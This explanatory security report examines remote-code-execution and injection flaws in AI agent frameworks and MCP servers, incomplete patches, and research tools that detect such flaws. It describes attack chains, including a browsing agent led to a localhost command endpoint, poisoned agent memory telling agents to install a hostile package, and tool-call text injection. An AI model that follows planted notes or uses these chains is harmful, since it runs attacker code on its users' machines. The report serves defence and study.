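The attacks continued into the autumn. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical RCE flaw on October 18. Six days later, Ferris's *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (2026) described additions to Metasploit, a free toolkit that both security testers and criminals use to break into systems. Five of the six modules covered critical RCE flaws, one of them with a severity score of 10. An attacker with a ready-made module no longer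 needs to understand how Langflow builds a flow.

Metasploit also has a module for CVE-2026-93680, the authentication bypass that IBM announced on October 28. The module connects without credentials and lists the server's tools, but doesn't run any code. The Hacker News found neither of IBM's two 9.8-rated flaws in CISA's catalog as of October 30.

Attackers also still exploit old flaws. Posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe an attack on a VulnCheck decoy through CVE-2025-3248, 19 months after the fix. The attacker was looking for keys to AI services, and Microsoft had linked the attacker's network address to a campaign in which AI agents searched for leaked credentials.

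### AutoJack and the trouble with localhost

Developers often protect a tool by having it listen only on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so that other machines can't connect. Many then leave out the login because they assume that anything able to connect must belong to them.

An agent that browses the web breaks this assumption, because it runs on the developer's machine and opens pages that strangers wrote. Microsoft researchers demonstrated the danger with an attack they named AutoJack. It targeted AutoGen Studio, a visual interface for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework.

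The target was an endpoint that connected the interface to MCP tool servers. It used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. Three weaknesses combined:

- The endpoint checked only that a connection came from a page on localhost. This is a standard defence against hostile pages in a developer's ordinary browser, but it gives little assurance when an agent on the same machine can make connections too.
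- AutoGen Studio's login code skipped the MCP addresses. Its designers had expected the endpoint to check logins itself, and nobody wrote that check. An operator who turned on logins through GitHub or Microsoft protected the rest of the interface but left this endpoint open.
- The address of the connection could include a description of an MCP server to start, consisting of a command and its arguments. AutoGen Studio ran the command without checking whether it was an MCP server at all.

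Each of these flaws is fairly minor on its own. A field that starts programs gives the developer no new power if only the developer can reach it. A missing login matters less when outsiders can't connect.

Microsoft's researchers combined the three flaws using a small web-summarising agent. A user gave the agent the address of a hostile page, and the agent opened it in its own browser. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio and supplied a command, which AutoGen Studio ran with the developer's permissions, opening the Windows calculator on the developer's desktop.

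A user's request for a summary was enough to make the agent open the page. Prompt injection could also have steered it there, but the attack didn't need the model to follow a hidden instruction or make any other mistake. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have opened the page.

Microsoft's explanation does not fully account for how the page passed the localhost check. A browser labels each connection with the address of the page that opened it, no matter who is operating the browser. A page on the attacker's site should therefore have failed the check, even in the agent's browser. Microsoft calls its demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept", and a page on the same workstation would have carried an acceptable label. A remote attacker might have needed another step. However, the check does not stop an agent that can run code, because a program other than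 a browser can put any label on a connection.

#### Which builds had the flaw

AutoJack affected very few people. The endpoint existed only in AutoGen Studio's development code on GitHub, between the addition of its MCP feature and change b047730, so only developers who built the program from GitHub during that period were exposed. Microsoft's researchers downloaded the published package, version 0.4.2.2, from PyPI, the site from which most developers install Python software. They searched all 55 of its Python files and found neither the endpoint nor any mention of its address. This contradicts two passages in Microsoft's write-up that suggest the faulty login code was also in the PyPI package.

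After the repair, a separate request must first store the command on the server under a random identifier, and the WebSocket connection can refer only to that identifier. The login code also no longer skips the MCP addresses, but this doesn't help operators who leave AutoGen Studio's login mode set to `none`.

Microsoft doesn't mention any new limit on which programs AutoGen Studio can start, although it recommends such a limit to other developers. It also advises them to require a login for local services that can run code, and to run browsing agents under a different operating-system account from the developer's.

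### MCP settings that start programs

AutoGen Studio's command field was an ordinary part of MCP. An MCP client can connect to a tool server over a network, or it can start the server as a local process and exchange messages with it directly. To start a local server, the client needs to know which program to run and with which arguments, so the server's entry specifies both.

Fields that specify what to run are reasonable in a settings file on a developer's laptop, because the developer can already run any program there. They become a problem when a framework puts them on a web page. Whoever fills in the form to add a tool server then decides what the host runs, even though the form looks like routine data entry.

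Researchers at OX Security reported this weakness in several projects in 2026. LangChain-Chatchat, an application for chatting with one's own documents, had an MCP management page that outsiders could reach (CVE-2026-30617). An attacker could add a server with any command, and the host ran that command when an agent later used MCP tools. Agent Zero, a general-purpose agent framework, accepted a similar server definition as JSON and ran its command as soon as somebody applied the settings (CVE-2026-30624).

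Here the framework takes a command as input, so the attacker can send one directly instead of hiding it in other data, as with the city name in the hotel search. Careful quoting therefore can't help. Passing the arguments separately and avoiding a shell wouldn't help either, because the attacker chooses which program runs.

The framework has to start a program before it can exchange messages with it to test whether it is an MCP server. A malicious program can therefore steal a password file and exit before the test is complete, though the failed connection may leave an error in the logs.

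An allowlist of programs only partly solves the problem, because many people start MCP servers with a general launcher that downloads and runs a named package. If the list permits the launcher, an attacker can name their own package, so the list has to cover arguments as well. Developers disagree about whether each framework or MCP itself should be responsible for these checks. Either way, the framework still needs to restrict who can change the settings, which it has not done if strangers can reach the interface.

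### Paperclip and Ruflo

Requiring a login doesn't help much if anyone can create an account. Paperclip is an open-source server that organises agents into simulated companies, and an agent's settings can include a program for the server to run. Creating a company directly required administrator rights, but Paperclip's import feature, which created a company from supplied data, didn't check for them.

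By default, Paperclip let anyone register, and a new user could approve their own request for an access key. An attacker who knew only the server's address could therefore open an account, import a company containing an agent with a hostile command, and start the agent. This worked even on servers with logins turned on.

Another Paperclip flaw let an agent, or an attacker who stole its access key, run commands on the host. Either could use the key to change the agent's settings, including a command that the server ran while preparing the agent's workspace. An operator would not expect a key meant for one agent in a larger team to allow this.

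In both cases, Paperclip identified the account making the request but didn't check whether that account should be allowed to choose a command. This is a different mistake from Langflow's open code checker, and more login pages wouldn't fix it.

Ruflo, a framework for coordinating teams of coding agents, had a flaw that let an attacker who reached its server alter the memory its agents keep between tasks (CVE-2026-59726). An upgrade replaces the program's code but normally leaves its stored data alone, so anything the attacker had written into that memory would remain, and the agents would keep reading it into their prompts.

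Suppose an attacker adds a note to the agents' memory that the team always installs a particular package before running its tests. The operator upgrades, and the attacker can no longer reach the server. A week later an agent looks up how the team runs its tests, finds the note and installs the package, which contains the attacker's code. The attack works only if the model follows the note, which isn't certain, but agents consult their memory in order to act on it.

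Removing false notes from an agent's memory is harder than replacing Langflow's signing key, which takes a few minutes and invalidates every forged token, because a false note can look just like a true one. The operator can delete the memory or restore a copy from before the server was exposed, if one exists and somebody knows the date. To keep what the agents have learned since then, the operator has to read the memory entry by entry, and a plausible instruction is easy to miss among a few thousand notes.

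## Why patches leave other routes open

An upgrade can leave false notes in an agent's memory, as with Ruflo. It can also be an incomplete fix, which leaves the flaw exploitable through routes the patch didn't cover.

Developers usually check a fix by rerunning the reporter's demonstration. If it fails, the reported attack no longer works, but people who install the update tend to assume that untrusted data can no longer reach the dangerous operation at all. One failed attack is poor evidence for that. Suppose a developer using Semantic Kernel's hotel search let the model fill in both a city and a neighbourhood. A patch that sanitized only the city would block a demonstration that used the city, but an attacker could put the same text in the neighbourhood.

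### Four kinds of bypass

Sometimes a patch guards one caller of a sink but leaves another unguarded. Langflow's developers put the code checker behind a login, but the public-flow endpoint kept passing visitors' code to `exec` (CVE-2026-33017). To prevent this, developers have to find and guard every caller or put the check at a point that all callers pass through.

A program may also have several sinks that do the same job, and guarding one does not protect the others. PraisonAI's tool loaders, described below, failed in this way.

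With a blocklist, an attacker can use the same route and change only the input. PraisonAI's `execute_code` filter let a program escape through `__self__` because that name wasn't on its blocklist.

A patch can add a check where input enters the program and leave the code that uses the input unchanged. Langflow checked file names in URLs, but its storage code would still write to any path, so an upload that skipped the check could write outside the user's folder (CVE-2026-33309).

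One patch can fail in more than one of these ways. An advisory for CVE-2026-44336 listed four vulnerable handlers (functions that each answer one type of request) in PraisonAI's MCP server. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47394*, the developers wrote a function to check file paths but applied it to only three of the four. They missed the fourth, `workflow.show`, and two neighbouring handlers that had the same fault but weren't in the advisory.

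The developers also didn't change the dispatcher, the code that passes a request's arguments to a handler. The advisory had identified it as a root cause because it didn't check the arguments against the tool's declared schema. A stranger could therefore still read any file that the server's account could read, including login keys. Fixing only the dispatcher might not have helped much, since a schema that requires a string would accept a malicious path.

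### PraisonAI's five loaders

Developers can add their own tools to PraisonAI by writing them in a file named `tools.py`. According to OSV's *GHSA-2g3w-cpc4-chr4* (2026), the framework automatically loaded this file from the current working directory. Loading a Python file runs the code in it, so anyone who could get a `tools.py` into that directory, for example through a shared project or a cloned repository, could run code on the machine when somebody launched PraisonAI there.

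Two advisories dated April 10, 2026 cover this behaviour. The fix for CVE-2026-40156 concerned `tool_resolver.py`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) lists that file too, along with `call.py` and the code that loads tools for the command line. For CVE-2026-40287, the developers added an environment variable, `PRAISONAI_ALLOW_LOCAL_TOOLS`. PraisonAI was supposed to load local tool files only if an operator set the variable to true. OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version.

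The switch was sensibly off by default, but the developers checked it in only two places. A third loader, in `templates/tool_override.py`, did not check it. PraisonAI used that loader every time it ran a recipe, which is a packaged workflow. The loader looked for `tools.py` in the working directory and the recipe's folder, and ran whatever it found.

This was the worst loader to miss. To exploit the original flaw, an attacker had to get a file onto the victim's machine. OSV's *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj* describes how the recipe server would fetch the file for them:

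1. The attacker published a recipe in a public GitHub repository, with a hostile `tools.py` beside it.
2. The attacker asked a PraisonAI server to run the recipe. By default, the server required no login and accepted recipes from any GitHub repository.
3. The server downloaded the folder and checked its contents, but the check allowed Python files.
4. The server loaded `tools.py` while assembling the recipe's tools, before it contacted a model.

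The reporter confirmed the bypass on version 4.6.31 on April 25, 15 days after the advisory for the original flaw. The test recipe had no steps, so the server returned an error, but only after running the file. An operator who saw only the failed request in a log might have thought the attack had failed.

The bypass became CVE-2026-44334, and version 4.6.32 fixed it. OSV published the advisory on May 6 with a severity score based on a local attack, although its text describes a remote one. An operator who ranks flaws by whether attackers can reach them over the network could easily have ranked this one too low.

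After the change in 4.6.32, two functions in `agents_generator.py` still loaded Python files named in an agent's configuration without checking the switch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) calls that change a "chokepoint refactor", which suggests that every request must pass through a single place. Kai Aizen and Avraham Shemesh reported the two functions; Aizen had also found the string-formatting bypass in `execute_code`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) dates that advisory to May 29.

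| Advisory date (2026) | Identifier | Where the fix applied | PraisonAI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | CVE-2026-40156 | `tool_resolver.py` | 4.5.128 |
| April 10 | CVE-2026-40287 | `tool_resolver.py` again, and `api/call.py` | 4.5.139 |
| May 6 | CVE-2026-44334 | `templates/tool_override.py` | 4.6.32 |
| May 29 | CVE-2026-47398 | Two functions in `agents_generator.py` | 4.6.40 |

The advisories together describe five loading functions in four files. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64824*, which reproduces Aizen and Shemesh's report under another CVE number, notes that each patch dealt with only some of the calls to `exec_module`, the Python function that runs a loaded file. The last two loaders had been in the code throughout, and a search for `exec_module` in April would probably have found all five.

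Aizen and Shemesh suggested copying the switch into both remaining functions and accepting tool files only from a list of approved locations. Copying the switch would close the known routes, but a sixth loader added later would be unguarded until somebody copied the switch there too.

Version 4.6.40 fixed several other remaining flaws, including those in the MCP handlers and the `execute_code` escape through `print`. It also fixed a tool that generates servers. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47393*, the tool was still generating servers with login turned off by default after an earlier advisory had described the problem.

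### *Beyond the Patch*

In November 2026, Garware, an independent researcher, used PraisonAI's loaders to test how much a failed demonstration attack proves (*Beyond the Patch*, 2026). Garware ran two tests on each of three versions. One repeated the attack reported for CVE-2026-40287, and the other tried to load a file through the recipe loader. Both checked whether PraisonAI would run a local tool file with the switch off, which it must not do.

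The planted file only left a marker showing that it had run. For flaws in other frameworks, Garware checked whether a harmless tool had run, whether a program could reach a marker file outside its permitted folder, or whether an expression could reach Python's import function, without calling it.

A test can also find nothing because it is broken. If a loader crashed on every file, for instance, a hostile file wouldn't run and the flaw would look fixed. Garware therefore paired each test with a positive control, an authorised action that had to succeed. For PraisonAI, this meant turning the switch on and checking that the file did run. Each test had three possible verdicts:

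- "Violation" meant that the control worked and the forbidden action succeeded.
- "No violation observed" meant that the control worked and the forbidden action had no effect.
- "Inconclusive" meant that the control failed, whatever else happened.

Garware then checked the test program itself in 14 scenarios, 12 of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run. The program gave the expected verdict in all 14.

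In version 4.5.139, the planted file ran through both routes. In 4.6.31, the original attack no longer worked, but the file still ran through the recipe loader. In 4.6.32, neither route worked. A developer who had only repeated the original attack would have concluded that 4.6.31 was fixed.

The advisory lists 4.5.139 as the fix for the original flaw, but Garware inspected the published packages and found no trace of the switch in that version. It was present in 4.5.140. Users who upgraded to 4.5.139, as the advisory recommended, were therefore still open to the reported attack.

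Garware also compared versions before and after the fix for five other flaws. Three were in Langroid: the `full_eval` escape, a path traversal in its file tools, and a flaw that let a message with a forged sender trigger a tool. The other two were path traversals in CrewAI and in Agno, another agent framework. In every case, Garware observed a violation in the older version and none in the newer one.

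Garware's findings on CVE-2026-37007, a flaw in CrewAI, could help operators choose which release to run. The CVE record gives no fixed version, and other databases had inferred that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. Garware found that 1.11.0 could still write outside the intended folder and that 1.11.1 blocked such writes.

Only the PraisonAI experiment tests the main idea, because the other five tried different inputs on the reported route rather than testing a separate one. CVE-2026-44334 was already public when Garware began, so the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a known bypass but not that it can find a new one. Garware chose flaws that were practical to test offline, so the six cases can't show how often fixes fail.

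The PraisonAI tests called the loading functions directly, not through a server, although the reporter of CVE-2026-44334 had already demonstrated the attack on a running server. Nobody else has repeated Garware's measurements. The paper also describes the loaders in `agents_generator.py` as unpatched, but OSV's July record lists version 4.6.40 as the fix.

### One guard or five

Guarding each route separately is risky because the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of routes. Suppose a program has five places that load files, and a developer who tries to guard them all has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance of guarding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one stays open. With ten places, that chance rises to 65%. If all the places instead call one shared function that contains the guard, the developer has to get it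 right only once, and the chance of failure is 10%.

The 10% is made up, and real misses aren't independent. A developer usually looks for all the loaders with the same search, so a search that misses one may miss others for the same reason. Every fix before 4.6.40 missed both loaders in `agents_generator.py`. In the extreme case, the developer finds either all five loaders or none. The chance of leaving anything open is then only 10%, but a failure leaves all five open. The average is still half a missed loader per patch, the same as if the misses were independent.

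The risk also varies between places, because a developer is very unlikely to miss the one named in the report. If that place is certain to get a guard, the chance of missing at least one of the other four is 34%.

A shared guard has drawbacks. A mistake in it exposes every route, and it may lack information that its callers have. Langflow, for example, has to run code for a logged-in user and refuse it from a visitor, so a guard placed at `exec` would need to know who had sent the request. The guard also works only if every route calls it. PraisonAI's loaders ran files separately, so the developers would first have had to make them share one function.

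### Incomplete fixes in ordinary software

Developers of ordinary software make the same mistakes, but nobody knows exactly how often. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 CVEs that had open-source patches and found 1,646 with more than one patch. Many of the additional patches applied the same fix to other versions of a program. In 641 cases, or 2.6% of the 25,113 CVEs, the initial fix was incomplete.

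The true share is probably higher. PraisonAI's loader fixes, for example, have separate CVE numbers, so a count like this would probably treat them as several flaws rather than one flaw that took several attempts to fix. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of 12%, but that also includes patches that introduced a new fault.

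According to Qi and colleagues, patches leave other routes open partly because vulnerability reports often describe only one attack path, so developers patch that path first. This explanation fits PraisonAI well. Code injection also appears to need repeated patches more than most weaknesses do, since it ranks tenth among weaknesses with several patches and sixteenth among those with one.

Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete or faulty fixes in the Linux kernel and found three common causes: developers misread the symptoms of a crash, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new mistake while writing the fix. In one case, developers repaired a fault in several of the kernel's file systems but forgot tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Similarly, PraisonAI's developers guarded two of its loaders but forgot the recipe runner.

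Incomplete fixes can last for months. Liu and colleagues found that most of those in the kernel went undetected for 50 to 200 days. In the broader collection, among incomplete fixes with a known interval, developers finished about two thirds within a day, but 37 took more than a month.

#### Flaws that attackers came back to

Stone (2022), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, examined the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) discovered in use during roughly the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some cases, including one in Windows and one in Chromium, the vendor had blocked the path used in the demonstration exploit but left the root cause in place, so attackers reached the same flaw another way.

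The share was similar for the full year. Google counted 17 of the 41 zero-days covered in *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) as variants of previously reported flaws.

These figures describe the flaws attackers chose to use, so they don't show that 40% or 50% of patches fail. Attackers have good reason to choose variants, since the original report and patch show them where to look. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes the pattern to attackers taking "the path of least resistance". Even if only a few patches in a hundred are incomplete, attackers can exploit those few repeatedly.

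#### Patches written by models

Language models also tend to write patches that block the reported attack without fixing the underlying flaw. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of two models on six recent flaws. Of the 6,080 patches the researchers analysed, 26% fixed the flaw without breaking something else. Giving the models only correct guidance raised this share to 31%, while wrong guidance reduced it to 15%.

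More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, text from users could reach an expression evaluator. Both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the text, but an attacker might find another way to write the same expression. The proper fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

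The researchers deliberately chose flaws that needed changes in several places, so the models would probably do better on simpler ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But an earlier test had a similar result. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found that 24.8% of 319 model-written patches for 64 Java flaws were fully correct.

### Worse patches or closer scrutiny

PraisonAI's record can't fairly be compared with the much lower figure of 2.6%, because researchers have gone through its patches one by one, looking for what the developers missed. Few of the 25,113 flaws in the broader collection are likely to have had that much attention. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about popular programming languages, where better analysis tools make incomplete fixes easier to find.

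A quick series of bypass reports may be a good sign, because it suggests that people are checking the patches. The reporter confirmed the recipe-loader bypass 15 days after the advisory for the original flaw, whereas incomplete kernel fixes often went unnoticed for months. A project with no follow-up advisories may have excellent patches, or nobody may have checked them.

Counting CVE numbers doesn't settle it either, because the loaders in `agents_generator.py`, like PALChain, have more than one.

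There are still reasons to expect agent frameworks to do worse. They often have many routes to the same interpreter, so patching one leaves others open. Several also rely on blocklists for Python or JavaScript, but these languages give attackers almost unlimited alternatives to whatever is blocked. New code arrives quickly too. OSV lists 28 vulnerable PraisonAI releases from 4.5.139 to 4.6.31, the last of which was out by April 25, about two weeks after the advisory for the original flaw. A developer who added a loader in any of them could have opened another route without touching the security fix.

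In the existing cases, agent frameworks have failed in the same ways as older software, and their many routes and weak filters probably make such failures more common. These cases don't show how much more common. A fair comparison would follow every security fix in a group of agent frameworks and a group of similar web frameworks for the same length of time, with researchers spending equal effort on each, and nobody seems to have made one.

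### Looking for variants and testing the rule

Stone recommends four kinds of work after a vulnerability report. Root cause analysis identifies the mistake that made the attack possible. Variant analysis looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Patch analysis checks whether the proposed fix removes the root cause, and Stone suggests showing the fix to the person who reported the flaw before release. Exploit technique analysis studies what an attacker gains from the flaw and how they use it, so that developers can try to block the technique too.

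For PraisonAI, root cause analysis would have identified the mistake as running a tool file without the operator's permission, whichever function loaded it. Variant analysis could then have gone like this:

1. Search the code for every call to `exec_module` and for other functions that run a file.
2. For each call, trace the file's path back to where it comes from, such as the working directory, a configuration file or a downloaded recipe.
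3. Decide whether an attacker could influence the path or the file's contents.
4. Send every remaining call through one guarded function, and delete those that nobody needs.

Searching by name is easy but can miss code that does the same thing under another name. Searching by pattern can find some of that code. Using a tool that compares the structure of fixes, Liu and colleagues checked 1,615 kernel CVEs and found only two unreported incomplete fixes, which the kernel developers could then repair.

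Automated tools are less useful for judging whether a fix is complete. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning models that detect vulnerable code, and none reached 50% accuracy on this task. The models often gave the same label to a function before the fix, after the incomplete fix and after the final one, because the versions differed by only a few lines.

Once the developers have a fix, they can write a regression test, a check that runs automatically whenever the code changes. Such tests usually repeat the reported attack, but a better one for PraisonAI would check that `tools.py` never runs while the switch is off. It would place a harmless copy of the file in each location and start the framework through every entry point, including recipes and agent configurations. Like Garware's experiment, it would then turn the switch on and check that the file ran, to confirm that the test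 can detect it running.

Tests like this have to stay in place because old flaws can return. In another post, Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were using it by 2022.

A test of entry points covers only the ones its developer has listed. For PraisonAI, a second test could search the source code and fail if any file other than the approved loader called `exec_module`. That would catch a new loader as soon as someone wrote it, even if nobody had added it to the list.

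Such tests cannot make a blocklist like the one in `execute_code` safe, because even a suite that includes every known escape can miss one not yet discovered.

Variant analysis takes time, but users may need protection immediately. Stone acknowledges that speed and thoroughness can conflict. Developers can release a temporary fix first and a proper one later. Qi and colleagues describe how the developers of Chamilo, an online learning platform, first restricted access to dangerous uploaded files and then, 16 days later, added a filter to the upload code. If users know from the advisory that a fix is partial, they can keep the server off the internet or turn the feature off until the full repair arrives.

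## How common these flaws are

Langflow, PraisonAI and n8n account for many of the known cases, but that may only be because researchers examined them closely. Measuring how common such flaws are requires examining a whole group of projects in the same way, including projects with no known flaws. Several teams have tried this since 2023. The share of projects in which they found ways to run an attacker's code ranged from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because the teams chose different software and counted different things.

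### LLMSmith's search through the frameworks

The first systematic attempt came from Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, who presented their final version in October 2024. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at the sink and works backwards:

1. It takes a function that runs code, such as `exec` or `eval`, and searches the framework's files for that name.
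2. In the matching files only, it maps which functions call which, and picks out those that call the sink.
3. It searches for the names of those callers, and repeats the process until it reaches a public function that developers use in their own programs.
4. The researchers read each chain of calls and try to trigger it.

In LangChain, for example, one call chain leads from `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which builds an agent for questions about tables, to a Python tool that calls `exec`. The agent calls this tool through a class it inherits from, so a simple search would miss the link. LLMSmith has extra rules for such calls and traced six of the eight that the researchers knew about.

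LLMSmith saves a great deal of time by searching only matching files. It got through all 11 frameworks in under a minute, while an existing tool that maps whole projects had produced nothing for LangChain's 1,600 or more Python files after 24 hours. However, LLMSmith records only which functions call which, not whether an attacker's text can pass through the whole chain of calls, so the researchers had to check that by hand.

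LLMSmith found 51 call chains, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities in 10 of the 11 frameworks, and 19 of them allowed remote code execution. The exception was Auto-GPT, which ran the model's code in a separate container. In most frameworks the chains averaged two to five calls, so the flaws were not hidden deep in the code.

The total of 20 flaws depends on how much software the researchers examined and what they counted as one flaw. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an earlier count of 13 flaws in six frameworks, or about two per framework, which is also the rate in the final count. Three of the 20 flaws are in different LangChain functions but share a single CVE number.

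One flaw on the list was in Langflow's code checker. The researchers had a 2023 CVE number for it, but it was still unfixed when Horizon3.ai reported it in 2025.

#### From frameworks to working applications

A flaw in a framework harms nobody until an application exposes it, so the researchers also attacked 51 applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for programs that used six of the flawed functions. The other 27 came from app directories and social networks, where the researchers couldn't see the code and had to guess from the descriptions.

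The researchers sent each application a series of prompts, starting with simple sums. In an early test, they asked for the hash of a random string, which a model of that period couldn't work out without running code. They needed this test because some applications returned plausible output for programs they had never run.

The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51. Sixteen ran the researchers' code, and one was open to SQL injection. On 14 of the 17, an attacker could have taken full control of the server.

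This one-in-three figure overstates the danger to applications in general, because the researchers picked ones that were likely to be vulnerable. But it also counts 13 applications, out of 51, that didn't work. Of the 24 known to use a flawed function, seven didn't work, and the attacks succeeded on 14 of the other 17. A working application built on one of these functions was therefore usually exploitable with the models of the time. Of the 21 working applications without visible code, only three were exploitable, and nine of the other 18 couldn't run code at all.

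### Attacks on complete agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, tested finished agents from the start. Their tool, AgentFuzz, uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzers make small random changes to their inputs, which works poorly when the input is an English sentence that has to get an agent to use one particular tool.

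AgentFuzz first finds call chains that end in a sink. A language model reads the function and class names along each chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz sends the request, measures how close the program came to the sink, then changes either the task or the argument. It reports a flaw only if the sink runs the test input.

One popular agent had a document-search tool that passed part of the query to `eval`, but only if the query contained a certain field name. Random prompts would almost never trigger the `eval` call. AgentFuzz could infer the tool's purpose from its name and then adjust the query to meet the condition.

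The researchers tested 20 widely used open-source agents that people reach through a web service. They found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them and confirmed that all 34 were exploitable.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report that AgentFuzz was 33 times as precise as LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports on the agents they tested were real flaws. LLMSmith's own developers, however, exploited 44 of its 51 chains. Part of the gap probably arises because LLMSmith's developers checked whether a framework function could run harmful code, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a user's prompt could get through a whole application to the sink.

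AgentFuzz looks only for sinks on a prepared list and tests only attacks that a user types as prompts. It would probably miss an endpoint like Langflow's code checker, which runs code without involving a model.

Coding agents did about as badly. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight popular ones by intercepting their messages and reading or reverse-engineering their code, and found 15 security issues. In five of the agents, these combined into an attack that ran arbitrary commands under default settings, without asking the user for approval. The paper withholds the agents' names because the vendors were still dealing with the reports, so readers can't check how many of the 15 issues received a CVE number.

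### Bugs in 273 tool servers

The largest test of running software covers MCP servers. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) began with 13,875 records from a public collection. They removed duplicates, projects that had been archived and projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, then kept only servers written in Python or JavaScript. Many of these would not start or needed an account with an outside service, which left 273 servers with at least one tool that ran successfully.

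The fuzzer ToFu takes its rules from the tool descriptions provided to the model. If a tool is described as reading "a file within the workspace", ToFu tries file names that lead outside the workspace and monitors which files the tool opens. A language model chooses checks from a set of 74 and writes the first inputs, but ordinary code determines whether a tool has broken a rule.

ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers.

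| Bug | Number | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Get hostile text back unaltered, which may run as a script if a web page displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reach files outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Add false lines to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Get the tool to send out sensitive data |
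| Command injection | 3 | Run operating-system commands |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Possibly read data the tool should have deleted |

43% of the servers had at least one bug, but only about 1% had one that let an attacker run commands directly. Some of the path traversal bugs might also lead to code execution if the tool can write files.

The number for command injection is also low because Ananto and colleagues did not treat a tool as faulty for doing its advertised job, such as a script runner running scripts. Another research tool, VIPER-MCP, does count such cases. It recorded an exploit when its agent told a tool that runs AppleScript, a scripting language for Macs, to print a system file. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert. Both results are defensible, because the tool works as described but a planted instruction could still use it to run an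 attacker's commands.

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in 11 servers (4%). CodeQL, a widely used program that searches source code for known kinds of mistake, flagged 95, and a code review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. Together, the six tools flagged 206 different servers (75%). The share of servers reported to have problems therefore depends heavily on which results are counted, and some of the findings concern reliability rather than security.

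The true number of bugs is probably higher than 253. On one server, 122 of the 123 tools failed because nobody had logged in to the service behind them, yet it still counts as a server without bugs. ToFu also tested most tools for only a minute. It reported 427 to 436 possible bugs in each of three identical runs, but only 342 turned up in all three.

The researchers also tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, and found the same weakness in every one. If a user gets the model to repeat text formatted as a tool call, the framework executes it as a real call. This lets the user choose the tool's exact arguments, but it runs code only if one of the available tools can.

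### Sorting published vulnerabilities

Other researchers start from reported vulnerabilities. This gives them much larger samples, but they learn nothing about undiscovered flaws.

#### Flaws that need the model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) separated flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model from other flaws in AI software. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI projects, and searched three public databases for vulnerabilities. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888. Five researchers then read the records and reconstructed how each attack worked.

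They judged that 2,772 were unrelated to language models. Another 75 affected systems built around a model, but the attack did not need the model. Only 41, or 1.4% of the total, needed the model for the attack. These include the flaws in LangChain's calculator and vLLM's tool-call parser.

Ma and colleagues report a similar result for an older collection, in which 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities needed a model. Both collections include many libraries for training or running models, so neither figure gives the share for agent frameworks. But both figures show that almost all the flaws counted as "AI vulnerabilities" are ordinary software flaws.

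The 41 flaws resemble those LLMSmith found. In 20 of the 41, a program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries the model wrote, seven involved its choice of tools or arguments, and seven came from displaying or parsing its output.

Just over half of the 41 flaws have a critical severity score, a larger share than in any comparison group. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how much larger. Some gap between the groups is expected because most of the 41 flaws allow code execution, and such flaws usually score high.

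An earlier study by Shen and colleagues, which Ma and colleagues list for comparison, collected 221 vulnerabilities from 50 components. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that the study showed agents are vulnerable to code injection, SQL injection, command injection and path traversal.

#### Whether models can repair them

Ma and colleagues then had AI systems try to repair the flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models and checked each patch against two sets of tests. One set contained several variants of each attack, so a patch that blocked only the reported version would fail. The other checked that the software still worked.

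On average, the systems' first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower on these flaws than on conventional ones. About 72% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. A model can fairly easily block an attack by disabling a feature, but it has more trouble stopping dangerous queries while keeping a query tool useful.

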